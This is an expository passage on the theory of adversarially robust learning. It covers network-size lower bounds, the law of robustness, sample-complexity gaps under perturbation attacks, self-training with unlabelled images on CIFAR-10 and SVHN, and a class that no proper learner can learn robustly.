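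Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, measured complexity by the number of parameters in a ReLU network, whose units output max(0, t) for a weighted sum t of their inputs. They assume that examples with different labels always lie at least 2s apart. A robust classifier then exists for every radius below s. Writing A for the set of positive inputs and B for the negative ones, it takes the sign of

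(distance from x to B − distance from x to A) / (distance from x to A + distance from x to B),

a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1/s. The open question was whether a network of reasonable size can compute something close enough to it.

| What the network must do | Parameters that are enough | Parameters that are necessary in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Classify n training examples robustly | about nd | about √(nd) |
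| Classify new data robustly, classes separated | exponential in d | exponential in d |
| Classify new data robustly, classes also separable by a linear rule | exponential in d | exponential in d |
| Classify new data robustly, data on a k-dimensional surface | roughly exponential in k | exponential in k |

The second row shows little about how adversaries affect the required network size, because Li and colleagues prove that networks in that setting need exponential size even for low standard error. The third row is more informative. When the classes are linearly separable, an efficient algorithm can learn an accurate linear classifier from a number of examples proportional to d, yet every network of less than exponential size may have a robust error above some positive constant.

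The proof resembles Nakkiran's second construction. It uses a grid of K^(d−1) points in the first d − 1 coordinates, where K is 1/(2s) rounded down, and each point has an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for positive points and slightly below 1/2 for negative ones, so a threshold on that coordinate classifies every point correctly. But the adversary can move every point to exactly 1/2 in that coordinate, and then only the position in the grid indicates the label.

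A robust network must therefore reproduce the arbitrary labels from the positions. If networks of some size could do this for every labelling, their VC dimension would be at least K^(d−1). Allowing a robust error of 10% only lowers this bound to 0.05 K^(d−1). With s = 0.05 and d = 13, the grid has 10¹² points. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with the number of parameters p, so p must grow exponentially with d. The same argument applies to any other class whose VC dimension is polynomial in p.

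Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, more than poor algorithms, explains why robust accuracy falls so far between training and test data. Their theorem shows that this is possible but gives no evidence that it happens with photographs. They prove that for each network size, there is some labelling of the grid that no network of that size can fit. But a regular labelling, such as positive on the left half of the grid and negative on the right, needs only a small network. For the conjecture to hold, image labels would have to look like an arbitrary table once the adversary has removed the fragile clues, and people's ability to recognize slightly altered images counts against that.

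Real data also vary in fewer ways than their number of coordinates suggests. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, have an intrinsic dimension k of about 10. They summarize the network size for such data as exponential in k. In the detailed theorem, the exponent is of order k log d and the base contains √d, so the size still grows with d, though much more slowly than before. The theorem also restricts the adversary to moving an input to another point on the same k-dimensional surface. An attacker who changes pixels freely will usually leave that surface, and the theorem gives no network size for that case.

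### Whether training finds the complex rule

A hypothesis class may contain a robust classifier that training never finds. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on artificial data in which some coordinates separate the labels into five alternating bands and others into seven. When the perturbation was small, adversarially trained networks relied entirely on the simpler five-band coordinates. When it was larger, perfect robust accuracy was still possible but required both kinds of coordinates, and adversarial training failed, producing classifiers with 50% standard and robust accuracy. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for ordinary training: a network that minimizes training error fits simple features first and can ignore complex robust ones.

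*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that robustness to four gradient-based attacks tended to improve as the learned function became more complex, which fits Nakkiran's hypothesis. Against Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's output scores, simpler functions could be more robust. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the attack, and resisting one family of attacks does not guarantee low robust error.

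### The law of robustness

The product nd in Li and colleagues' table also appears in a theorem about smoothness in Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They consider real-valued functions f, with labels between −1 and 1 and squared-error loss. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant Lip(f) with respect to Euclidean distance. If f outputs 1 at a positive example, its sign cannot change within distance 1/Lip(f).

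Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. No function can have a lower expected squared error on fresh data. Suppose f nevertheless has a mean squared error of at most σ² − γ on the training set, for some γ > 0. It must then have fitted part of the noise. The law of robustness states that, with high probability over the training set, every such f in a class with p parameters satisfies

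Lip(f) ≥ (γ/σ) √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithmic factors.

To fit n noisy examples in d dimensions with a bounded Lipschitz constant, a model needs on the order of nd parameters, whereas about n are enough for fitting alone. The class must therefore grow with the amount of noisy data to be fitted, whereas in the textbook account the amount of data needed grows with the size of the class.

The law rests on four assumptions:

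- The labels contain noise. Otherwise the class might include a smooth function that is simply correct.
- The model fits the training set below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping the training at the noise level could avoid the conclusion.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions of them are nearly constant. Formally, a function with Lipschitz constant Λ differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cΛ²)), for a constant c. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere have this property when scaled to a typical length of about 1.
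- The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and the function changes at a limited rate as they vary.

Without the last assumption, a one-parameter class could fit anything, because a single real parameter of unlimited size could index a list of all smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke build a three-layer network that does something similar.

For the proof, suppose that each label is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and fix one function f with Lipschitz constant Λ before drawing the data. The mean of f is at least 1 away from at least one of these two values. By isoperimetry, f takes the value farther from its mean with probability at most exp(−d/Λ²), ignoring constants. To fit the data perfectly, f must take that value on roughly n/2 independent training inputs, which has probability at most about exp(−nd/Λ²). A class of N functions therefore contains a perfect fit with probability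 at most N exp(−nd/Λ²). This probability is tiny unless ln N is at least nd/Λ².

A class with p bounded parameters is infinite, but a finite grid of parameter values approximates all its members. For this grid, ln N is proportional to p, up to a logarithmic factor. A perfect fit then requires p to be at least about nd/Λ², so Λ must be at least about √(nd/p). The general proof uses correlation with the noise instead of a perfect fit.

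### What the law gives for a real dataset

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The value of √(nd/p) is about 12.4 for a network with p = 1 million parameters, 3.9 with 10 million, and 1 with 154 million. Taken at face value, a Lipschitz constant of 3.9 guarantees a safe radius of only 0.26 around a positive example with output 1, on data whose typical length is 1.

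These figures leave out several factors, including γ/σ, which is at most σ because γ is at most σ². If noise flips 2% of ±1 labels, σ is 0.28, and multiplying by this factor reduces the 3.9 to at most 1.1.

The constants matter even more. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version in which all of them are explicit. Its lower bound is

(γ/512) √(nd/(cQ)), where Q = p ln(48WJ/γ) + ln(16/δ).

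Here W is the diameter of the parameter set, J is the rate at which the function changes with the parameters, and both are at least 1. With the most favourable values, W = J = c = γ = 1, and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the bound for 10 million parameters is about 0.004. This is useless because two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart, so any perfect fit to labels of 1 and −1 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The bound would exceed 1 only for classes with fewer than about 150 parameters. The theorem also requires nγ² to be at least 4,096 ln(16/δ), which at n = 50,000 means γ ≥ 0.69, so noise would have to flip at least 22% of the labels. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, and the true value may be much closer to the simple formula's 3.9, but that figure is an estimate of scale that nobody has proved as a bound for CIFAR-10.

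The right value of d is uncertain too. Bubeck and Sellke showed that, for data on certain curved surfaces, the law holds with the surface's own dimension in place of d. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 30, nd would be 1.5 million, and a network with 10 million parameters would exceed it. Bubeck and Sellke used rough effective dimensions to estimate that robust models for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, but they called the discussion behind this estimate highly speculative.

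### Smooth functions that are not robust classifiers

The law bounds the Lipschitz constant from below. It does not imply that a large model will be smooth, or that a smooth model will have low robust error on new data.

Bubeck and Sellke's example of a smooth fit illustrates the second point. They place a bump of radius 1 around each training input, with height equal to its label, and f is the sum of the bumps. On a high-dimensional sphere, random points are about 1.4 apart, so no bump affects the fit at another training point. The function fits all n labels exactly, has a bounded Lipschitz constant and uses n(d + 1) parameters, so the law is nearly tight. But a new input is also about 1.4 from every training point. f is zero there, so it gives no information about the new input's label, even if the labels followed an easy rule.

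A steep function can also give a robust classifier. In the earlier example with positives at +1 and negatives at −1, let f(x) be 1,000x, with its values clipped to the range from −1 to 1. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, but its sign is the threshold at 0, which has zero robust error for ρ = 0.3 because f is steep only near 0 and the adversary cannot move any example that far. The Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, whereas robust error depends only on the neighbourhoods of likely examples. Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust error on new data a "fantastic open problem".

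### Weaker assumptions

Several later results still measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant but relax the assumptions. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured a bound of √(n/m) for two-layer networks with m neurons and no limit on the weights. The preprint *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear units.

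The proof relies on each ReLU unit putting a kink in the function along a hyperplane. Kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, and the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant Λ can jump by at most 2Λ. This limits the size of every kink, whatever the original weights were, so the counting argument applies again. At d = 3,072, a network with 10 million parameters has about 3,255 neurons, so √(n/m) is again 3.9. The logarithmic factor divides this by roughly 5, before accounting for an unspecified constant.

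Dropping the isoperimetry assumption weakens the bound much more. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved two bounds for arbitrary data in a bounded region (both described in Peter's survey of related work). One is of order √(n/p), which is about 0.07 in the CIFAR-10 example. The other is of order n^(1/d), which is about 1.004 in the same example and does not depend on p.

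Peter's extensions lie between these extremes. One replaces isoperimetry with a weaker form of concentration, in which the probability of a deviation larger than t falls exponentially in t instead of t². Another treats data from a mixture of sources and uses the average of their isoperimetry constants instead of the largest, which Bubeck and Sellke's argument needs. With ten equally likely sources, nine with constant 1 and one with constant 100, using the average makes the bound about three times as large as using the largest. A third extension covers functions with several outputs, and a fourth covers inputs that form a Markov chain, where each input may depend on the one before.

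Sample-size conditions limit what these theorems cover. The version with weaker concentration requires Q ≤ 61n, so with 50,000 examples it applies to at most about 790,000 parameters, even with the most favourable values. The Markov version requires n to be at least about 2,700 Q, which allows only three parameters at that sample size. All four results are lower bounds on a Lipschitz constant, so they extend the law but don't connect it to robust error.

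### Attempts to reach robust error

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses Bubeck and Sellke's open problem. It begins with the gap between robust loss on new data and on the training set, where robust loss is the largest squared error within distance ρ of an input. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise. If f has mean squared error of at most σ² − γ on the unaltered training set, its robust training loss is at most (√(σ² − γ) + ρ Lip(f))², because an attack changes each output by at most ρ Lip(f). Its robust loss on new data is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise in new labels. A smooth function that has memorized noise can therefore look robust in training but fail on new data. For example, if f perfectly fits coin-toss labels of ±1, with Lip(f) = 1 and ρ = 0.3, its robust loss is at most 0.09 on the training set and at least 1 on new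 data.

More and colleagues then combine this gap with a standard upper bound on how far training and test loss can differ in a class of smooth functions. This again gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which for the class as a whole is of order n^(1/d), the same 1.004 as before. For functions with small robust loss, the bound varies with ρ, but in the CIFAR-10 example it is positive only if a constant they do not evaluate is below about one half. Neither bound involves p or gives an upper bound on the robust error of a trained model. The paper relates the two quantities but does not solve the open problem.

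von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, come closer for classification. They replace the Lipschitz constant by the average distance from an example to the classifier's decision boundary, which makes sense for functions that output only labels. They assume isoperimetry and a finite class in which even the best classifier has an error of at least γ. Under mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions, every classifier in the class whose training error is at least γ below that of the best has an average distance of at most

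(constant/γ) √(ln|H| / (nd)),

provided that ln|H| is at least n and d is large. Since ln|H| plays the role of p, a large average distance again requires about nd parameters. Without the conditions on shape, the bound weakens to the order of ln|H|/(n√d). In small experiments with image classifiers, von Berg and colleagues found that the average distance grew with network width and then levelled off.

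This law has a consequence for robust error on new data that the paper does not draw. If an example lies within ρ of the decision boundary, the adversary can choose between two predictions, one of which is wrong. If the average distance to the boundary is 0.1, then by Markov's inequality at most a third of new examples are more than 0.3 away, so the robust error at ρ = 0.3 is at least two thirds. A classifier that comes from too small a class and has fitted the noise must therefore have high robust error.

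The consequence is weak for networks of realistic size. A network with p parameters stored as 32-bit numbers belongs to a finite class with ln|H| of up to 22p. For 10 million parameters on CIFAR-10, the square root is about 1.2, which rules out very little even before including the constant. For infinite classes, von Berg and colleagues bound a different quantity, the average size of the classifier's score, divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. That ratio never exceeds the average distance to the boundary, so a small ratio does not prove that the classifier is easy to attack.

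The converse, that enough parameters make a classifier robust, is false in general. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on random-feature models, which keep a randomly chosen first layer fixed and train only the last one. In the settings they studied, these models remained non-robust however many parameters they had. Another family, which approximates a network by its linear response to small changes in the weights, reached the smoothness the law allows once p was around nd.

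## How much extra data does robustness need on a given distribution?

Even if the hypothesis class contains a robust classifier, the learner has to find it from examples, and the number n it needs depends on the distribution D. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built two artificial distributions to study how many examples a learner needs for low robust error. In both, the adversary may change every coordinate by up to ρ. A single example can be enough for low standard error on either distribution.

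### Gaussian data

In the Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. The vector θ, which the learner does not know, has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1.

Consider a linear classifier with weights w. On a fresh example, the score y⟨w, x⟩ is normal with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The adversary does the most damage by moving each coordinate by ρ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ρ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Therefore

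rob(w) = Φ((ρ‖w‖₁ − ⟨w, θ⟩) / (σ‖w‖)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Setting ρ = 0 gives the standard error.

Suppose the learner sees one example and uses w = yx, which is θ plus noise. In high dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to θ, so ⟨w, θ⟩ is about d, and for large σ the length of w is about σ√d. The average score is then about √d/σ² standard deviations above zero. If σ grows no faster than d^(1/4), this ratio does not shrink as d grows, so one example remains enough. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough for standard error β when σ ≤ d^(1/4) / (5√ln(1/β)), or about d^(1/4)/10.7 for an error of 1%. This condition is conservative, since the formula above gives 1% error for large d at σ of about 0.65 d^(1/4).

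The same weights are fragile because each is mostly noise. On a fresh example the noise in different coordinates cancels, but the adversary can exploit every noisy weight at once. For large σ, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8σd, so the attack lowers the score by about 0.8ρσd, while the average score is only d. With ρ = 1/4, the reduction exceeds the average score once σ is above about 5.

Averaging yx over n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The attack then takes away about 0.8ρσd/√n, which is less than d once n exceeds about 0.64ρ²σ². If σ² is proportional to √d, the averaging learner therefore needs a number of examples proportional to ρ²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove, for σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32, that the average has robust error of at most 1% with high probability if

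- n ≥ 1, for ρ up to d^(−1/4)/4;
- n ≥ 64ρ²√d, for ρ between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.

### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

A cleverer learner than the averaging one cannot do much better. Schmidt and colleagues draw θ itself at random, with independent standard normal coordinates, and show that every learning algorithm has expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 if

n ≤ ρ²σ² / (8 ln d).

The proof conditions on the training set. Let z be the average of yx over the n training examples. Then θ is normally distributed with mean m = nz/(σ² + n) and equal variance in every coordinate. Given only the training set, a new positive example is therefore normally distributed around m and a new negative example around −m, with the same variance.

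If no coordinate of m exceeds ρ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both labels then produce the same distribution, centred at zero. Any classifier's error rates on the two labels then add up to 1, so its average error is 1/2. The coordinates of m are normal with variance n/(σ² + n), and the largest of d such variables is about √(2 ln d) standard deviations from zero. The attack therefore stays within the limit ρ as long as n is below the order of ρ²σ²/ln d.

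This argument does not depend on the form of the classifier or the time taken to compute it, so it applies to every hypothesis class and every improper learner, and enriching the class cannot help. For large d and a radius such as ρ = 1/4, the linear classifier with weights θ has almost no robust error. Even the linear class therefore has almost no robust approximation error, and the difficulty is entirely estimation error.

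The adversary also does not need to know the classifier, because m depends only on the training set. The attack is therefore a single adversarial distribution D′, which shifts the mean of each label. It is not α-effective, in the sense of the 2016 "no free lunch" argument, for any appreciable α, because the classifier with weights θ is robust to it. Learners fail against it only because they have too little data to find that classifier.

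The bound averages over θ, so an algorithm can do better than it on some values of θ if it does worse on others. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a learner with correct prior information about θ could succeed with fewer examples, and that real data may have less noise than the model assumes.

### The size of the gap

A numerical illustration needs an unrealistically large d, because at ordinary dimensions the lower bound is below one example. Suppose d = 10¹⁶, σ = d^(1/4)/32 = 312.5 and ρ = 1/4. One example then gives a standard error of practically zero. Under attack, the lower bound shows that every algorithm fails with 20 or fewer examples, while the upper bound guarantees success with 400 million. If every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, applying the formula for rob(w) directly shows that the averaging learner needs about 4,000. The theorems don't settle whether another algorithm could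 succeed with fewer.

At d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, the gap in sample size is small. With σ = 4.8, a classifier trained on one example has a standard error of about 1%. Its robust error at ρ = 1/4 is about one half, but averaging five examples brings that below 1%.

The gap also narrows if ordinary learning is harder. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) set σ² = √(dn₀) in the model, so that n₀ examples give a standard error of at most 1/3. Averaging then reaches a robust error of 0.1% with 4ρ²√(d/n₀) times as many examples. This multiple is large only if d is far greater than n₀/ρ⁴ (256n₀ for ρ = 1/4). With d = 3,072, n₀ would have to be well below 12 for the multiple to be large. The theorem proves that robustness can require many more examples, but it does not imply a gap for a task of this dimension that already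 needs thousands of examples for standard accuracy.

Others have extended the result to more distributions. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves a similar gap for more general Gaussian models. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) summarizes work by Dan and colleagues (2020) that covers all mixtures of two Gaussians with equal covariance and opposite means. Dan and colleagues measured excess error, the amount by which a learner's error exceeds the lowest achievable error. Excess standard error can fall at least as fast as L_std·d/n, while excess robust error for the hardest mixtures falls no faster than L_rob·d/n, where L_std and L_rob are the lowest achievable standard and robust errors. Both rates fall as 1/n, and the gap comes from how much the attack raises the lowest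 achievable error.

### Binary features and a thresholding step

In the other distribution that Schmidt and colleagues study, every coordinate of the input and of θ is +1 or −1. Each input coordinate independently equals y times the matching coordinate of θ with probability 1/2 + τ, and the negative of that product otherwise. Nakkiran's easiest task is the special case in which τ = 0.01 and every coordinate of θ is known to be +1, whereas the learner in Schmidt and colleagues' problem has to discover θ.

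One example again gives standard error of at most β with high probability, provided that τ ≥ (ln(1/β)/(2d))^(1/4). For linear classifiers, robustness again costs extra data. If ρ < 3τ and τ ≤ 1/4, every algorithm that returns a linear classifier has expected robust error of at least 1/2 − γ when

n ≤ ρ²γ² / (5,000 τ⁴ ln(4d/γ)).

When τ is proportional to d^(−1/4) and ρ is proportional to τ, the right-hand side grows like √d/ln d, as in the Gaussian model. If ρ exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has robust error of at least 1/6, regardless of the amount of training data.

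Rounding each coordinate with a threshold, which also solved Nakkiran's task, removes the need for extra data. The rounding undoes every change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for low robust error too.

The constants in the linear lower bound are too weak for moderate d, but a direct calculation shows the effect. Let d = 10,000, τ = 1/8 and ρ = 0.2. With the weights w = yx from one example, the score of a fresh example averages 625 with a standard deviation of about 97, so the error without an attack is negligible. The adversary can lower the score by 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000, so the plain linear classifier is nearly always wrong under attack. Averaging about 20 examples reduces its robust error to 1%. With thresholding, the weights from one example are enough for low robust error.

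Enriching the linear class with the thresholded classifiers can reduce the number of examples needed for robustness from about 20 to one, whereas the textbook account would lead one to expect an increase. The addition helps because it includes functions that are robust even when the learner has only a rough estimate of θ. It does not improve approximation error, because the linear class already contains a robust classifier. With weights θ, the average score is 2,500 and the attack removes only 2,000.

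The learner must still choose one of the new functions. A linear classifier and its thresholded version agree on every unaltered input, so ERM may return either. RERM on one example may also return either, because the weights yx give that example a score of 10,000 and the attack cannot bring it below 8,000, so both versions classify it correctly under attack. The reduction in data therefore depends on a designer who knows that the inputs are binary and makes the learner threshold them.

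### Image experiments

Schmidt and colleagues tested the same idea with neural networks on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers, with more than 600,000 training images). They used adversarial training with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves an image in a direction that increases the loss and pulls it back into the perturbation set if it leaves.

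On the full MNIST training set, robust accuracy was around 90% and nearly the same on training and test images. On CIFAR-10, the network classified every training image correctly even under attack, so it was flexible enough to be robust on the examples it had seen. On test images, however, its robust accuracy was only 47%, compared with a standard accuracy of about 87%.

To measure the effect of sample size, they trained networks on nested random subsets of each collection, with equal numbers from each class. For every subset size and test radius, they kept the best result over several training radii and, on SVHN, several network sizes. On all three collections, reaching a given robust accuracy took considerably more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. SVHN was large enough for both accuracies to level off, standard accuracy at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy.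 These results come from adversarial training of particular networks, so unlike the Gaussian theorem, they cannot show that every algorithm would need as many images.

MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so Schmidt and colleagues also tried thresholding them. They replaced the first layer of the network with two fixed filters, which output max(0, x − ρ) and max(0, x − (1 − ρ)) for a pixel value x. Networks with these filters needed significantly fewer images to reach good robust accuracy. At ρ = 0.1, using them gave almost the best robustness then known, without any other change to the network or its training. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the filters made no significant difference.

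Thresholding enlarges the linear class in the binary model but shrinks the class of functions available to the MNIST network. The original network could have learned these filters, so fixing them in advance leaves fewer functions to choose from. In both cases, the learner needed less data because it used functions suited to the data.

### Room between the classes

The two classes overlap in the Gaussian model, but in many real tasks they are well separated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore study data on which some linear classifier has zero robust error. They show that the amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on how far apart the classes remain after the adversary has used its full perturbation budget.

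A linear classifier has zero robust error only if its boundary passes between the sets of positive and negative inputs after each set is enlarged by ρ in every direction. If the enlarged sets touch, there may be only one such boundary, and the learner must see examples close to the edges of the original sets to locate it. The number of such examples it needs grows with d. Any boundary between the original sets gives zero standard error.

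Let κ be an upper bound on the data's diameter divided by its margin, the distance between the data and the best separating boundary. For any κ above 20, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that every learning algorithm has expected robust error of at least the order of d/n on some distribution that satisfies this bound. On the same distribution, the ordinary maximum-margin classifier has expected standard error of at most the order of κ²/n. Ignoring constants, with d = 3,072, κ = 21 and a target error of 0.05, these rates give about 61,000 examples for robustness and 8,800 for standard accuracy. The gap exists only when d is well above κ².

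If the enlarged sets do not touch, the data requirement no longer has to grow with d. A robust version of the perceptron achieves this. The standard perceptron goes through the examples one at a time and corrects its weights after each mistake. For each training example, the robust version finds the worst perturbation for the current weights and, if they misclassify the perturbed input, adds that input times its label to the weights. Its expected robust error is of order κ_ρ²/n, where κ_ρ is the same kind of ratio computed for the enlarged sets. The number of corrections it can make before the weights separate the enlarged sets has a limit that depends on κ_ρ.

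This bound doesn't contain d explicitly, but it can still depend on d through κ_ρ. If each coordinate can change by up to ρ, the perturbation set has a Euclidean diameter of 2ρ√d. κ_ρ² then grows in proportion to d unless the margin also grows like √d.

### Limits on the weights

For linear classifiers, the data requirement also depends on how the designer limits the weights. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, measure this with Rademacher complexity. Give each of the n training examples a random sign s_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity of a class of functions is

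R = average over the signs of the largest value of (1/n) Σ s_i f(x_i) in the class.

A class that can match random signs well can also fit a training set by chance. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of every function in the class exceeds its training loss by at most 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where R is the complexity of the losses.

Under attack, the score of a linear classifier changes from y⟨w, x⟩ to y⟨w, x⟩ − ρ‖w‖₁. The extra term adds at most ρ/√n times the largest ‖w‖₁ in the class to the complexity of the class. If ‖w‖ ≤ W, the largest ‖w‖₁ is W√d, so the added complexity is up to ρW√(d/n). If ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, the added complexity is at most ρW/√n, with no factor of √d. Yin and colleagues prove lower bounds that match these up to a constant. In their experiments on MNIST, penalizing ‖w‖₁ reduced the gap between training and test performance under attack.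 The gap grew with the dimension of the inputs.

The factor of √d matters less for images because the ordinary complexity grows at the same rate. With ‖w‖ ≤ W, that complexity is about W/√n times the typical length of an input, which grows like √d when pixels have a fixed typical size. If pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 and ρ is 8/255, the extra term is less than a tenth of the ordinary one.

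For neural networks, Yin and colleagues limit the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch a vector). They prove that the complexity under attack is at least of order ρ√(d/n) times this limit. Without an attack, a known upper bound depends only logarithmically on the dimension when the input lengths are held fixed. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the linear analysis to other kinds of perturbation and determines when the extra dependence on dimension appears.

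These lower bounds concern the worst function in a class, which a sensible learner may never return. Unlike the Gaussian theorem, they do not show that every algorithm needs more data. The next section compares worst cases over all distributions, which can give a different result from a comparison on one distribution.

### Paying with unlabelled data

An adversary causes a robust error on an example only if the classifier mislabels the original input or changes its prediction somewhere in the perturbation set. Therefore

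rob(h) ≤ err(h) + probability that h changes its prediction somewhere in U(x).

The last term does not involve the label, so a learner can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) uses a similar split to argue that, with enough unlabelled data, learning a robust model can be almost as easy as learning a standard one.

Carmon and colleagues prove that, in the Gaussian model, unlabelled inputs can supply all the extra data that robustness requires. They use self-training, in which the learner first trains a classifier on the n₀ labelled examples and uses it to guess the labels of the unlabelled inputs. It then multiplies each unlabelled input by its guessed label and averages the products to obtain the final weights.

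Suppose two thirds of the guesses are correct. The correct guesses contribute θ and the wrong ones −θ, so the average contains θ/3. This points in the same direction as θ, and the length of the weights does not affect a linear classifier's predictions. Most of the noise averages out as the number of inputs grows. Some remains because the guesses depend on the noise in the inputs, but its size is at most σ, which is small compared with √d. The final classifier can therefore be robust even though the one that supplied the labels was not.

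The theorem requires 288ρ²√(d/n₀) × n₀ unlabelled inputs for a robust error of 0.1%. For example, if n₀ = 10, ρ = 1/4 and d = 2.56 billion, then ρ²√(d/n₀) = 1,000. With labelled data alone, every algorithm fails with 57 or fewer examples, and averaging is guaranteed to work with 40,000. Self-training needs only 10 labels but 2.88 million unlabelled inputs, assuming 1,000 is large enough for an unspecified constant in the theorem. Under these guarantees, self-training uses 72 times as many inputs as averaging but 39,990 fewer labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently proves a similar result for the same model.

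Self-training needs more unlabelled data when some of the inputs are irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues find that if only half of the unlabelled inputs carry any signal about the label, self-training needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total.

Carmon and colleagues also tried self-training on photographs. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. They trained a network to recognize the CIFAR-10 categories, used it to select 500,000 more images from that collection, and excluded any that closely resembled test images. They then used an ordinarily trained network to predict labels for the new images and trained another network for robustness on the combined set. For SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 of the training images, which allowed a direct comparison with the true labels.

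| Collection and radius | Training images | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ρ = 8/255 | 50,000 labelled | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ρ = 8/255 | 50,000 labelled, 500,000 unlabelled | 62.5% | 89.7% |
| SVHN, ρ = 4/255 | 73,000 labelled | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| SVHN, ρ = 4/255 | 73,000 labelled, 531,000 unlabelled | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| SVHN, ρ = 4/255 | 604,000 labelled | 86.4% | 97.5% |

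Robust accuracy here means accuracy against the strongest attack tried, so a better attack could lower it. Carmon and colleagues also tested a method that guarantees accuracy against every perturbation within a radius ρ. At ρ = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the unlabelled images raised guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

On SVHN, the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 percentage points, and restoring their true labels added only 0.4 more. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on 8,000 labelled images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones had higher robust accuracy than a network trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone. Returns diminished, with the first 100,000 unlabelled images giving about half of the gain from all 500,000.

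Extra images do not make a model robust unless it is trained for robustness. When Carmon and colleagues applied ordinary self-training to the same CIFAR-10 images, standard accuracy rose to 96.4%, but robust accuracy was 0%.

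## Does robustness cost extra data in the worst case over distributions?

The Gaussian theorem concerns one easy kind of distribution, whereas a PAC guarantee has to hold on every distribution. For a class of VC dimension v, ordinary learning needs on the order of v/ε examples in the realizable case and v/ε² in the agnostic case. Robust learning cannot need fewer in the worst case, because an adversary with U(x) = {x} leaves the ordinary problem unchanged. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues asked how many more it can need. Two preprints from August and September 2026 show that it needs at most a constant factor more, provided the learner may return a predictor outside the class.

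### A class on which every proper learner fails

Montasser and colleagues built a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. For a given sample size n, the construction starts with 3n positively labeled points, spaced so far apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. For each choice of n of these points, the class contains one classifier that labels exactly one point negative in each chosen point's perturbation set. It labels everything else positive, including the 3n points themselves. No two classifiers share a negative point. With n = 2, for example, there are six points and 15 classifiers, each of which labels two points negative.

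The VC dimension is 1 because no pair of points can receive all four patterns of labels. If a classifier labels two points negative, both are among its flaws, and every other classifier labels both positive, so no classifier gives the two points different labels.

Now let D be uniform on 2n of the 3n points. One classifier has all its flaws near the n points that D leaves out, so its robust error is zero. The learner sees n examples, all positive, and must return a classifier with n flaws. It can keep the flaws away from the points it has seen, but at least half of the unseen points belong to D, and the learner cannot tell which. On average, at least n/2 flaws therefore fall near points of D, so the robust error is at least (n/2)/(2n) = 1/4. Every classifier in the class has zero standard error on D, so ordinary learning would need no data.

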